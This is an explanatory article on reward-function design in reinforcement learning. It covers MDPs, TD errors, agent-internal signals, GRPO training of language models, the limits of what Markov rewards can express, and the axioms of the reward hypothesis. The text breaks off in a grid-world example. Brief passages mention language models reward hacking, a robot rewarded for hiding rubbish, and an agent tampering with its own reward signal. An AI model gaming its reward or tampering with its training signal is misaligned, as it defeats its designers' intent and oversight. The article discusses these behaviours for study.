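# Specifying reward functions in reinforcement learning, and objectives that include agent-internal signals

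## Rewards, values and agent-internal signals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and race cars in video games, and they now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method is appealing largely because designers don't need to know the right actions in advance. They must still decide what the reward measures, and the agent will learn whatever raises it, including behaviour they never had in mind.

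Specifying a reward function raises the questions of who decides what earns a reward and whether the reward may depend on the agent itself, for instance on how far off its predictions were, or only on what happens in the world.

The usual view is that people decide what the reward is, even when it looks like a plain fact about the environment. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward was 0 on every move, +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, so the programmers had to pick one scoring rule that a computer could apply. The designers' choices are easier to see in Sony's work on the racing game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded the agent for progress around the track. When it met a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow behind and collect progress reward without risking a collision,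 so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

The second question needs some definitions first.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In chess, a state is a position on the board and an action is a legal move. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

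At each step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. It then receives reward $r_{t+1}$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The agent's training does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the largest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

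$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

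It is easy to write a reward function that looks sensible at each step but whose sum measures the wrong thing. Knox shows this in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a small grid in which the agent should reach a goal square as fast as possible, with no discounting. If the reward is −1 for every step until the goal, the return is minus the travel time, so maximising it means getting there quickly. If the reward is instead +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for other steps, the return counts steps towards the goal, and an agent can increase it without limit by repeatedly stepping away and coming back. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes and to leave out how to achieve them.

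The value function gives the expected return from a state, for an agent that follows a given policy from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The environment and the policy determine a state's true value, but in most problems of any size nobody knows it exactly. The agent has to learn an estimate, $\hat V(s)$, which might be an entry in a table or the output of a neural network. The two are easy to confuse because many authors call both "the value". The estimate changes whenever the agent learns something, even if the policy and the environment, and therefore the true value, stay the same.

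Agents often improve their estimates by means of the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The last term is what the agent predicted before the step. The first two terms together are a better-informed prediction, made one step later using the reward the agent received. A positive TD error means the step turned out better than the old estimate, and a negative one means it turned out worse. The simplest learning rule moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new one: $\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \hat V(s_t) + \alpha \delta_t$.

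### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, a corridor has cells A, B and C in a row, followed by a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the policy is to walk straight ahead.

The next step from C earns the reward of 1, so the value of C is 1. The reward is one step further from B, so the value of B is 0.9. It is one step further still from A, so the value of A is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

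Now suppose that the agent has learned nothing yet and all its value estimates are zero. Walking from A to B gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Walking from B to C gives 0 again. Only the step from C into the goal gives anything else: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. (The goal's own value is zero, since nothing follows it.) If the agent corrects each estimate in full after each step, with $\alpha = 1$, its first four runs produce these TD errors:

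| Run | Leaving A | Leaving B | Leaving C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves back one cell per run and then disappears, because by the fourth run the estimates equal the true values. The reward stays the same throughout, since every run gives exactly 1, at the goal.

### Rewards for outcomes and signals from inside the agent

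Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the conditions under which this holds. It also points out that "received" could mean either that the agent computes the number from its own observations or that an outside observer, such as the designer, supplies it. The hypothesis does not restrict what the number may depend on.

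An outcome-based reward depends only on what happens in the world or on the finished output, like the 1 at the end of the corridor. An agent-internal signal is computed from the agent's own estimates, predictions, attention or activations (the numbers passing through its network). Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, makes much the same distinction based on whether a signal's definition mentions any feature of the agent. If it doesn't, a designer can apply the signal unchanged to any agent. Otherwise, two agents can do the same thing and get different numbers.

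In the corridor, for example, an agent on its first run and an agent that has already done three runs might both walk straight to the goal. The outcome-based reward is 1 for each of them, but the TD error on the last step is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

Mathewson notes that a reward belonging to the agent does not provide a common measure for comparing agents, as an external reward does. However, whoever builds the environment no longer has to build a reward into it.

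A reward is outcome-based if an outside observer could check the event it depends on, even if that event happens inside the agent's hardware. For example, a can-collecting robot might lose 3 points whenever its battery runs flat. The battery is inside the robot, but anyone with a voltmeter could check it, so the penalty is outcome-based. Reinforcement learning conventionally puts the agent's boundary at the limit of what the agent can change at will, and places the reward calculation outside that boundary because the reward defines the task. Agent-internal signals fit this convention poorly. Learning changes the agent's estimates, so a reward computed from those estimates changes as the agent learns, even if the designer never changes the formula.

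### Three ways for an internal signal to enter training

Nearly every reinforcement learning system computes some agent-internal signals, and most of them have no effect on what the system rewards. It depends on where the signal goes. A common family of methods, policy gradients, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ after a run in roughly this direction:

$$\sum_t w_t \left(G_t - b_t\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

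The last factor is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely. The bracket sets the size of the update and whether it raises or lowers the action's probability. The weight $w_t$ also scales the update, and in the simplest version it is 1 at every step. An internal signal can enter this expression through $G_t$, $w_t$ or $b_t$.

**As a reward or a penalty.** The designer adds the signal to the reward, or subtracts it, so that it becomes part of the return $G_t$. An example is a bonus for surprise, which researchers call an intrinsic reward. Gershman goes further and replaces the reward with the TD error altogether. (He attaches the reward to the state the agent is already in, which shifts the time index by one.) If the estimates stay fixed while the agent acts, the intermediate terms in the sum cancel, and the expected discounted total of the TD errors comes to

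$$V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s),$$

that is, what the policy will earn minus what the agent had already predicted. From cell A this is 0.81 for the newcomer and 0 for the agent with correct estimates. Gershman concludes that such an agent will not try to reach states that it already knows to be valuable. For a single fixed goal that seems too strong, since the subtraction takes the same amount off every policy and leaves their order as it was. The conclusion does hold once the agent also selects its own goals, as Gershman's does. A goal whose value the agent already predicts correctly then scores zero, and one that it has underestimated scores more.

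An internal signal can be used **as a weight on credit**. Three moves led to the reward of 1 at the end of the corridor, and the training procedure has to divide the credit among them. It might treat all three alike, or it might use an internal signal, such as a network's attention to each step, to give one step a larger $w_t$ than the others. The weights don't change the run's reward, which is still 1, but badly chosen weights can slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

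The signal can serve as a **baseline** $b_t$, a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise. The usual choice is the value estimate. Suppose the agent in the corridor may also stand still, and on one run it wastes a step in A before walking to the goal. Its return from A is then 0.729, compared with 0.81 for a direct run. Without a baseline, the update raises the probability of standing still almost as much as it raises the probability of walking. With a baseline of 0.81, the direct run produces no update, and the slower run's return minus the baseline is −0.081, so that single run makes standing still less likely. The baseline does not change the average direction of learning over many runs, provided that it does not depend on the action taken.

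Only the first of these changes what the agent's training rewards. The TD error illustrates the difference because it can play more than one role. In actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), the TD error often replaces the whole bracket $G_t - b_t$. A poor critic can then mislead the actor, because the critic's estimate of the next state's value also replaces the rewards still to come. The return is then measured inaccurately, but it still consists of the designer's rewards. Gershman replaces the reward itself with the TD error, which changes the definition of the return.

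### How language models fit in

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. In a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, a grader gives each finished answer a score, and the training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group. Shao and colleagues introduced it in their DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. For answer $i$ with score $r_i$, in a group with mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

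$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token gets the same advantage (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026), so useful and pointless steps receive equal credit.

If the model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. The experiments in *Rewarding the Unlikely* leave such samples out of the updates. *Reinforcement Learning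 from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often draw far more answers per prompt than they do with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

GRPO uses the mean score of a group of the model's answers as its baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method it builds on, gets its baseline from a critic, which is an agent-internal signal. According to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dropping the critic cuts memory use by about half and avoids the problems that arise when a critic lags behind an improving policy.

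One internal signal usually remains as a penalty. The standard GRPO objective subtracts a term that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that GRPO adds this term directly to the training loss rather than to the reward. The term is meant to discourage reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores in ways the designer did not want. The grader's score may depend only on the finished answer, but with this term the full objective also depends on the probabilities the model gave to each token along the way.

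## What a reward can express, and who decides what it is

Textbooks usually present the reward as part of the problem. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook introduces finite MDPs as "the formal problem" that the rest of the book tries to solve, in a passage Marlos Machado quotes in his University of Alberta lecture slides. Machado's example is a grid where the agent earns +1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise, and can get stuck in a mud puddle with probability 0.9. The student is given the reward along with the grid and the mud, and only has to find a good policy.

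Outside the classroom somebody has to write the reward first. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe this with a designer called Alice and an agent called Bob. Alice decides what task she wants done, and then looks for a reward that will get Bob to do it. The reward belongs to the second step, and it can fail to convey what she settled on in the first. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, for example, Alice might describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. That picks out the best behaviour, but it leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Any reward function she writes will take a position on this, whether or not she has thought about it. (Some researchers separate the two roles further and have the agent compute its own reward, apart from the designer's score.)

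Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2021 post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that even if Alice chooses the reward, she does not also choose the states and actions. He was defending earlier results about which behaviour is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is best under most reward functions when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, because death leaves the player in a single final state. Critics objected that this depends on how one counts states. Someone could model "killed by the red ghost" as an astronomical number of different final states, and then dying would be best under most reward functions.

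Turner replied that the number of states is a fact about the agent. It follows from how engineers encoded what the agent sees and can do, and from the rules of the game. If the agent's input is the same for a million versions of the game-over screen, those versions are one state.

A commenter on the post replied that this only moves the subjective decision to the choice of encoding. Turner accepts that many encodings are possible, but he claims that each has its own MDP and that nobody can redraw the states of an existing agent. The commenter's point matters more for a designer, who can usually still choose the encoding when she writes the reward. Turner also notes that the encoding determines which reward functions anyone can express. For example, if a vehicle has to follow a target and the state contains only the distance between them, a reward for staying close works well, but no reward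 can penalize the vehicle for entering a particular street, because the state doesn't record where the vehicle is.

### Three kinds of task

To find out which tasks a reward can convey, Abel and colleagues first had to define a task. They use three definitions:

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies she would be happy with | All of them have the same, highest expected return, and every other policy has less |
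| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than, worse than or as good as others | Expected returns agree with every comparison she listed |
| Ordering of trajectories | The same comparisons, for sequences of states and actions | The returns of the sequences agree with every comparison |

The orderings may be partial, so Alice can leave some pairs uncompared. Ordering trajectories lets her specify how the agent should reach a goal as well as which goal to reach. For example, she can say that it should arrive safely within thirty steps, or else get to a halfway point within twenty.

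The paper considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and Markov reward functions, which can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes it optimal. Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 whenever it doesn't. But if two policies differ only in states that the agent never reaches, they earn the same return, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of rewards, because the two policies lead to exactly the same events.

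### A task that no Markov reward can express

The real difficulty begins with two acceptable policies. Imagine two rooms, X and Y. In each room the agent presses either a left button or a right button, and then it moves to the other room whichever button it pressed. Alice is happy if the agent always presses left, and equally happy if it always presses right. She doesn't want it to press left in one room and right in the other. (This is the central example in Abel and colleagues' paper with the actions relabelled. In theirs, the agent has to use each of two actions in exactly one state.)

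No Markov reward can express this task. The agent goes to Y whichever button it presses in X, so its choice in X affects only the reward it gets there. The best button in X is therefore the one that earns more in X, regardless of what the agent does in Y. If Alice's two policies, "always left" and "always right", are both optimal, then left and right must be equally good in each room. The mixed policies, such as pressing left in X and right in Y, are then optimal too.

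She might relax her demand and ask only that both acceptable policies do better than both mixed ones, without having to tie. This doesn't help either. Write $V_{LR}$ for the expected return of pressing left in X and right in Y, and similarly for the others. Each policy's return is the sum of a part earned in X and a part earned in Y, so

$$V_{LL} + V_{RR} = V_{LR} + V_{RL}$$

Both sides contain the same four parts: left in X, right in X, left in Y and right in Y. The two sums are therefore equal, which would be impossible if both policies on the left-hand side were better than both on the right-hand side. Abel and colleagues show that Alice can't avoid this problem by choosing a different discount factor or different transitions between the rooms.

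The relaxed demand does help with some other tasks. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except "always right". If the three acceptable policies must tie, the equation implies that "always right" ties with them too. If they only need to beat "always right", she can give a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, which puts "always right" last.

It would be useful to know how often a designer will run into such tasks. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks a given task in a given environment. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over all state–action pairs, in which each pair's reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy uses that pair:

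$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The environment and the policy fix the counts $\rho^\pi$, so only the rewards are unknown. Each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the rewards can take any value. Restricting them to a fixed list of values makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

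The authors ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the two-room case is not an isolated exception, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a designer's own task is to be inexpressible, because people's actual tasks are not random sets of policies.

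Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward that works in a simulator may therefore not work in the real world, even if the states and actions are the same.

### Adding the last action to the state

Alice can solve the two-room problem by making the state record both the room and the last button the agent pressed. She can then give a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses that same button again, and 0 otherwise, including on the first press.

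With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that presses one button forever earns $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. An agent that presses left in X and right in Y switches at every step and earns 0. The agent misses one reward each time it switches, so the best behaviours are exactly the two that Alice wanted. The earlier proof no longer applies because it assumed that the action had no effect on the next state, whereas now the next state includes the button pressed.

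The rooms and Alice's wishes are the same as before. The task was inexpressible only because the description of the situation left out the last press. Adding past presses to that description gives the agent more states to learn about, and their number grows quickly with the length of its memory. If the agent remembers the last ten presses of two buttons, there are 1,024 combinations for each room. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on the whole history.

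Rewards based on agent-internal signals, such as a bonus for surprise or Gershman's prediction errors, change as the agent learns. To write one as an ordinary Markov reward, a designer would also have to include the agent's current estimates in the state. For a neural network, that could mean millions of numbers or more.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it, without fixing the environment beforehand. They define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because the world and the agent may behave randomly, the preferences also cover lotteries. The lottery $pA + (1-p)B$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means they are equally good.

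Their theorem has five axioms. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both | One that treats two outcomes as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | One whose preferences run in a circle |
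| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for $p$ between 0 and 1 | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average cost |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then for some $p$, $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ | Safety first at any price, with speed only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Pressing the same button as last time |

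Independence is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a taxi company wants its robot taxis to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A earns 2 and uses 10 units. Route B earns 5 but uses 12, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a taxi takes one of these routes on half its trips and route C, which earns nothing and uses 4 units, on the other half. Mixing A with C earns 1 and uses 7 units on average, while mixing B with C earns 2.5 and uses 8. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. Mixing both routes with the same third route has reversed the preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others, can violate the axioms.

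The continuity axiom fails when one concern has absolute priority. Suppose a designer ranks a fast, safe trip (A) above a slow, safe trip (B), and both above a crash (C). If safety has absolute priority, she prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely the crash. Once the chance of a crash is zero, she prefers A. Continuity requires some chance of a crash at which she is indifferent between B and the gamble, and there is none. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to develop an axiomatic framework for MDPs with ranked objectives of this sort.

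If a goal satisfies the first four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number, and lotteries rank by their expected utility. The reward for a step $t$ that follows a history $h$ can then be the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, but computing it may require remembering the whole history.

The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. In terms of utility, it says that putting a step $t$ before two histories changes the gap between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$:

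$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left(u(A) - u(B)\right)$$

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without assuming utilities, as indifference between two lotteries:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the two histories are equally likely, and under the axiom it doesn't matter which one starts with the extra step.

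The five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the current step, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a formula like this from the simpler condition that the past must not change the ranking of what comes next. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to this condition, given the first four axioms and a discount factor that may exceed 1.

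The two-room task violates the condition because Alice prefers that the agent repeat its last press, so her ranking of left and right reverses depending on which was pressed last. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to compute the reward from her own observations, which may include more than the agent sees, so Alice could keep track of the last press herself. The reward would then express her goal, but an agent with no record of its own presses would sometimes receive 1 and sometimes 0 for the same press in the same room.

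Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept this theorem but ask whether every goal should meet its conditions. They doubt completeness in particular. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the breakfast if it comes with slightly better coffee, whereas someone who can't compare them may be no closer to a decision.

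They also question independence, citing a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to also prefer the 11% chance of one million.

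The paper recommends that designers know what they give up when they write a reward, and consider other ways of describing goals. The objection that a reward must compare every pair of outcomes is weaker in practice than it looks, because a designer can leave two outcomes uncompared, as in the partial orderings above, and use any reward that respects the comparisons she did make. But the reward still assigns values to the outcomes she left uncompared, so the agent will act on comparisons that nobody chose.

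### Several goals, risk, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate set a higher standard than the two-room example did. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also distinguish correctly between imperfect ones. By this standard, rewards cannot express most tasks in the three classes they study.

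Their first class is tasks with several goals, each with its own reward $R_i$. They prove that if any single reward reproduces the designer's ordering of policies, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

This excludes giving some goals strict priority over others, judging a policy by its worst result on any goal, counting how many goals reach a threshold, and maximising one goal once another is good enough. The only exceptions are cases where the extra goals make no real difference.

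Suppose that each step can benefit either Ann or Ben by 1 unit, and that the designer judges a policy by the lower of their two average results. Always benefiting Ann gives her an average of 1 and Ben 0, and always benefiting Ben does the reverse, so the lower average is 0 in both cases. Tossing a coin at each step to choose between them gives each an average of 0.5, so the designer prefers it. But any weighted sum of the two averages scores the coin toss halfway between the other two policies, so it can't rank the coin toss above both.

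Another solution is to keep several rewards without adding them up. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. In the two-room task, two rewards are enough. The first subtracts 1 for pressing left in X and 1 for pressing right in Y. Over one visit to each room, the unwanted policy that does both scores −2, and no other policy scores below −1. The second reward subtracts 1 for pressing right in X and 1 for pressing left in Y, so only the other unwanted policy scores −2 on it. Alice can accept the policies that score at least −1 on both rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that goals that need several rewards violate at least one of their axioms.

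Other formal languages can also express things that Markov rewards can't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a two-state example to show that reward machines can. A reward machine records certain past events and changes the reward accordingly, which is similar to adding the last press to the state. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens eventually or always, can express the example too. But the paper also gives an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can express and linear temporal logic can't.

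Skalse and Abate's second class is tasks that involve risk. A cautious designer might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. If each outcome arrives in a single step, she can express this preference by transforming the rewards, for instance by taking square roots. The sure option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. This stops working when the return builds up over many steps. If she wants the square root of the total return, the first unit adds 1 and the second only 0.41, so the right reward for each unit depends on how many the agent already has, and the state may not include that total. Skalse and Abate prove that the only transformations of the return that are possible in general are rescaling it and adding a constant.

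Bowling and colleagues give a case in which the best policy needs memory. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance of that total. If the agent always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0. The second policy is better for any penalty greater than 2 per unit of variance, but an agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward or the state includes that reward.

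One common form of caution needs no memory at all, provided that the discount may vary from step to step. If the designer values an undiscounted return $G$ at $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more caution, then a step with reward $r$ followed by a return of $G$ is worth

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r+G)} = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\right) + e^{-\alpha r}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha G}\right)$$

This has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' formula, with $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$ as the new reward and $e^{-\alpha r}$ as the discount, so it meets all five axioms as long as the original rewards are never negative. Skalse and Abate don't allow such a discount because they use a single fixed discount factor.

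Their third class, modal tasks, depends on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots might walk through the same doors in the same order, but only one might be obeying the instruction, because the doors in the other's building lock behind it. A designer who knows the building could work out which rooms are traps and penalise entering them, but that reward would fit only that building.

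### What the reward is to the trained agent

So far, Alice has chosen a reward assuming that Bob will maximise it. Whether a trained agent has the reward as its goal is a separate question.

Turner argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward generally doesn't make it pursue reward. His argument concerns policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins when the button is pressed, so the update strengthens whatever led it to pick up the rubbish. The robot may later discover that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason why it should then start seeking button presses, since training has never strengthened any tendency to do so. His test for whether an agent pursues reward is whether it would reliably choose to get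 the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner rejects the argument that, because training selects agents for high reward, it should eventually produce agents that want reward. The same reasoning would imply that people aim to pass on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so, yet most people don't have that aim. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that accompanies reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object in the maze, an agent that seeks red objects will earn as much reward as one that seeks reward. Convergence theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy only on the assumption that the agent tries everything, and a real-world agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

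The argument is weaker for language models. They have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and training, so they can reason about reward early in reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen that reasoning. Turner added a note in 2025 admitting that he had overlooked this and that the question is empirical.

In his view, a designer should worry less about whether maximising the reward would be safe and more about what the agent is doing when the reward arrives. The designer still has to choose rewards carefully, because if the button-presser rewards a robot for hiding rubbish under the carpet, training will strengthen that behaviour, whatever goals the robot ends up with.

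de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from human and animal minds, where the reward seems to have two jobs. It has to be a simple signal that updates what an animal has learned, such as the taste of sugar, and it also has to be what the animal is ultimately after. De Font-Reaulx proposes that only the first job belongs to the signal. The signal is evidence about an unobserved quantity, which he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is.

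In the formal version, an unknown parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ of each step, and the agent receives a signal $o_{t+1}$. Ordinary TD learning still arrives at the right values, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table, if the signal is correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\right] = u_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

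If the signal is systematically wrong, the agent learns the wrong values. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent that should eat healthily but gets its signal from sugar.

He argues that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its own reward signal, because that would only produce misleading evidence. But describing the signal as evidence is not enough to prevent tampering. The TD update is the same under both views, so an agent that runs only that update will learn to value a faked signal like any other. To resist, it would need a model of where its signals come from and when to disregard them. A designer who adopts the evidential view therefore has to supply that model, along with a signal that is right on average.

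A commenter on *Reward Function Design*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, asked whether a reward constitutes what the agent values or is only evidence of it. Byrnes answered that, for him, a reward function is "whatever function occupies this particular slot" in a reinforcement learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to that function is then a technical question that depends on the algorithm. He said that most algorithms would produce an agent that maximises the reward if they had unlimited time and the agent had fully explored a finite environment. In other settings, the agent might care about the reward, ignore it or not know that it exists. Byrnes asked for an example of an algorithm in which the reward is only evidence. The commenter couldn't name a well-known one that fits well, but thought that some Bayesian methods could be adapted.

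Under Byrnes's definition, a designer has to write executable code for the slot and, separately, find out what agent the code produces. He illustrates the difference with people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. Their innate reward function would score taking it as good, but their learned value estimate scores it as bad, and they act on the estimate. A programmer who wrote that reward function to make an agent take the drug would get an agent that never tried it.

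## A grid world with food and water: the designer's score and the agent's reward

If any signal can serve as the reward in a learning algorithm, the reward doesn't have to describe what the designer wants. She can score the agent's performance separately, try many rewards, and choose the one that leads to the highest score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) did this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using a small simulated world that researchers now call the Hungry-Thirsty domain.

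The world is a six-by-six grid. Walls divide it into four rooms, with gaps to walk through. One corner has food and another has water. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink, and it has two bodily states, hunger and thirst. Eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. A thirsty agent can't eat, so it has to keep walking between the two corners.

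The task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase it. Singh and colleagues were interested in how evolution might have given animals their rewards, and the score represents evolutionary fitness.

Their agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

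$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is a TD error, calculated as if the agent will next take the action it estimates to be best. The agent usually does, but occasionally it takes a random action instead. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, and the agent starts it with estimates close to zero. The food and water may be in different corners in different lives.

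The candidate rewards depend only on hunger and thirst, so each is a list of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such lists. For each one they simulated many lives and averaged the task scores. The winner looked like this:

| Bodily state | Added to the task score | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
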